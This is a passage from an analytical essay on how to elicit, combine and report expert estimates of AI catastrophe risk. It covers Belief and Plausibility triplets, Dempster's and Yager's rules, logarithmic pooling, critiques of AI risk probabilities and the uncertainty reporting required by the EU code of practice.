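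Murray and colleagues draw values for all the factors from one expert's distributions at a time. This avoids mixing different experts' answers, which lowered the mean in Froolow's simulation. They then combine the results for all the experts into one distribution.

The combined distribution does not separate each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. A wide spread could come from confident experts who disagree or from unsure experts who agree. Publishing each expert's distribution would show the difference.

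The experts varied greatly in confidence, and they disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models' probabilities were similar to the human experts', but their quantities were often lower, so their estimates of total risk were lower. Their estimates were also less uncertain, especially for more capable AI. Replacing human experts with language models could therefore narrow a published range without any new evidence about attacks.

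Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the figures mainly so that critics can identify the estimates they dispute. In a small test of such scrutiny, the SaferAI researchers gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and a subject with a long record of incidents.

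Participants in a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) doubted whether standard methods of questioning experts would work for such new and technical subjects. Few people understand both AI development and a particular field of risk, so they wanted to test language models as substitutes for experts, although some were concerned that this approach lacks empirical support.

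Biological risk has less historical data than cyber risk, so expert judgement matters more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes asking experts how much AI would help at each stage of a biological attack. A simulation would combine their answers into a distribution for the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Safety measures could then take effect when a chosen percentile of this distribution crosses a limit.

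Percentiles preserve more of the range than a mean does, but the choice of percentile can decide whether one expert's opinion matters. Suppose eight of nine equally weighted experts are certain that the chance of success is 0.001, and the ninth is certain that it is 0.25. The mean is about 0.029. The 85th percentile is 0.001, the estimate of the eight, and the 90th is 0.25, the estimate of the ninth. If the limit is 0.01, a rule based on the 90th percentile triggers the safety measures and a rule based on the 85th does not.

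### Belief, Plausibility and the unseen faces of a die

Experts could also report how much they don't know as a separate number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends this in a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. ("P(doom)" is a common informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three faces that nobody has seen. Of the other three, one has a star and two are blank. The Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces could also have stars. Someone who judges by the visible faces alone would give a probability of 1/3.

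Lohn writes an expert's opinion on AI risk as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief in catastrophe is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N). Written as [C, N, I], the opinions [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 0.25. But the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for the first and 0.997 for the second, because the second expert has almost no evidence either way.

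This difference can change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs 0.3 of the loss it prevents. It is not worth taking if the probability of the loss is 0.25. Under the worst-case rule, it is still not worth taking for the first triplet, but it is for the second, because the probability could be as high as 0.997.

The two triplets have the same probability only because Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance. The pignistic rule from the first section, which splits the ignorance equally, gives 0.25 for the first triplet and 0.499 for the second. An analyst who publishes a probability calculated from a triplet should therefore publish the triplet too.

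Triplets can also help show what two groups disagree about. Lohn uses the survey medians of 0.001 for sceptics and 0.25 for concerned participants. If the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned participants' were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], the two groups would have equal Belief in catastrophe. They would disagree only about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so this is only one possible explanation of the gap between the medians. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it will not.

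### Combining two experts

Lohn considers two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. Suppose they are also 85 and 80 per cent certain, respectively, of no catastrophe. Multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe, which leaves 0.29 for conflict.

*Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Plausibility is the same because neither expert expressed any ignorance. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

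Lohn also works through two other interpretations of the same answers. In one, the remaining 85 and 80 per cent are pure ignorance. In the other, the analyst considers each expert only 30 per cent reliable, keeps 30 per cent of their stated certainties and counts the rest as ignorance.

| Interpretation of 15% and 20% | Dempster's rule, Belief to Plausibility | Yager's rule, Belief to Plausibility |
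|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 0.32 to 1 | 0.32 to 1 |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | 0.042 to 0.042 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| The same, with 30% reliability | 0.078 to 0.58 | 0.076 to 0.59 |

The interpretation of the experts' figures can matter more than the rule used to combine them. A precaution that costs 0.1 is worth taking across the whole range in the first row. In the second row, it isn't worth taking under Dempster's rule, while Yager's rule leaves the choice open. An analyst who knows only that the experts said 15 and 20 per cent can't tell which row applies.

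Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts each report a Belief of 0.15 and ignorance about the rest, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80. That figure would be far too high if they had all read the same articles. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*, which takes a geometric average of each part of their triplets and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the case with 30 per cent reliability, it gives a Belief of 0.052, which lies between the two experts' figures.

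Lohn writes that without ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem, but this is true only if the experts started from even odds. If both had started at 0.01 and reached 0.15 and 0.20 through independent evidence, the formula in the first section would give a combined probability of about 0.81, while Dempster's rule would give 0.042.

The brief acknowledges that no rule is always best and that some give paradoxical results. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 per cent certain that a patient has meningitis, another is 99 per cent certain of concussion, and each gives the remaining 1 per cent to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and treats the rest as ignorance.

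Lohn also concedes that experts may report Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probability, because they have less practice with these measures. The main reason to use them is to communicate uncertainty better. The triplets do this well for a single expert, but a combined triplet can hide as much as an average does. A reader of Yager's result can't tell whether the experts reported the ignorance or it came from a conflict between them.

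### What external Bayesianity means

In the brief, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling partly for its *external Bayesianity*, which Lohn explains as meaning that the order of combining experts does not matter. The term properly means that pooling the experts' probabilities and then updating on shared evidence gives the same answer as having each expert update before pooling.

For example, two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.001 and 0.25, and a test then gives a result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The geometric mean of odds, which is logarithmic pooling with equal weights, gives about 0.15 whether the panel pools or updates first. The arithmetic mean gives about 0.59 if the panel pools first and 0.39 if it updates first. External Bayesianity, the property that this order does not change the result, is therefore useful to a panel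 that expects new evidence.

It does not make the order of pooling irrelevant. Suppose three experts report 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Pooling the first two with equal weights and then pooling the result equally with the third gives about 0.155. Starting with the last two and then pooling the result equally with the first gives about 0.055. The analyst can avoid this by pooling all three at once, which gives about 0.094. The brief's explanation works if "combining" with a third expert means updating on that expert's report as new evidence, but not if it means pooling again.

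### Are the numbers fit for policy at all?

The objection in the section on surveys comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024). They consider three ways to justify a probability. A car insurer can use records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. An astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves the forecaster's personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster has a good track record.

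A thought experiment shows why a track record wouldn't help in judging a forecaster's estimates of tiny risks. One forecaster always knows the right probability. Another gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1 per cent. If the right probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks many times over without noticeably damaging a good record.

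The argument is strong for ordinary forecasting tournaments, but the huge numbers depend on the mix of questions. If a thousand questions each asked about an event with a true chance of one in a thousand, about one of those events would happen. The second forecaster's answers would imply ten, so the exaggeration would soon be obvious. Such tests would reveal a general habit of exaggerating small risks, but not whether someone understands AI.

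Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This approach avoids choosing a probability, but its second condition can have the same effect as choosing a very low one. For a precaution whose only benefit is to prevent catastrophe, the condition amounts to using the lowest estimate, as the best-case rule does. If the range is 0.001 to 0.25, the precaution must cost less than 0.001 of the loss it would prevent.

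One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that restricting AI development would increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to do good if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. A policy that does good in both cases is worth adopting across the whole range, so the decision doesn't require a single probability. But many of the disputed policies, including bans and pauses, do good in only one of the two cases.

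Another reader raised a problem for both sides. To know how much a policy would change the risk, a government needs an estimate of the risk without that policy. That baseline is fairly clear for an asteroid. For AI, it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to meet customer demand. Two experts who report different probabilities may be assuming different amounts of future safety work.

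Defenders of forecasting add that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, though a vaguer one. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes the idea that governments can put some risks in a separate "speculative" category and give them low priority.

### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign it agree to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is.

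The code lets developers express these estimates as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable format, in numbers or words. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment and in their safeguards. They also have to explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model in their reports to the EU's AI Office.

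These rules allow a developer to report a range but do not require one. If two developers' experts all gave probabilities between 0.001 and 0.25, one developer could report "moderate risk" and the other "0.1 to 25 per cent", and both formats would be acceptable. A safety margin can protect against the upper end of the range, but a reader who sees only the final decision can't tell how large the margin was or how much the experts disagreed. The public may see even less, because developers publish only summaries of their reports, and only when needed to assess or reduce the risks.

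*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends a higher standard for important decisions, based on work by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. In 1996, she described six levels of detail in treating uncertainty, the first of which only identifies a hazard. At the fifth level, analysts combine everything into a single curve that shows how likely each amount of damage is. At the sixth, they show a family of curves, so decision makers can see how uncertain the probabilities are. For SaferAI's cyber model, this could mean publishing nine curves, one for each expert, alongside the combined one.
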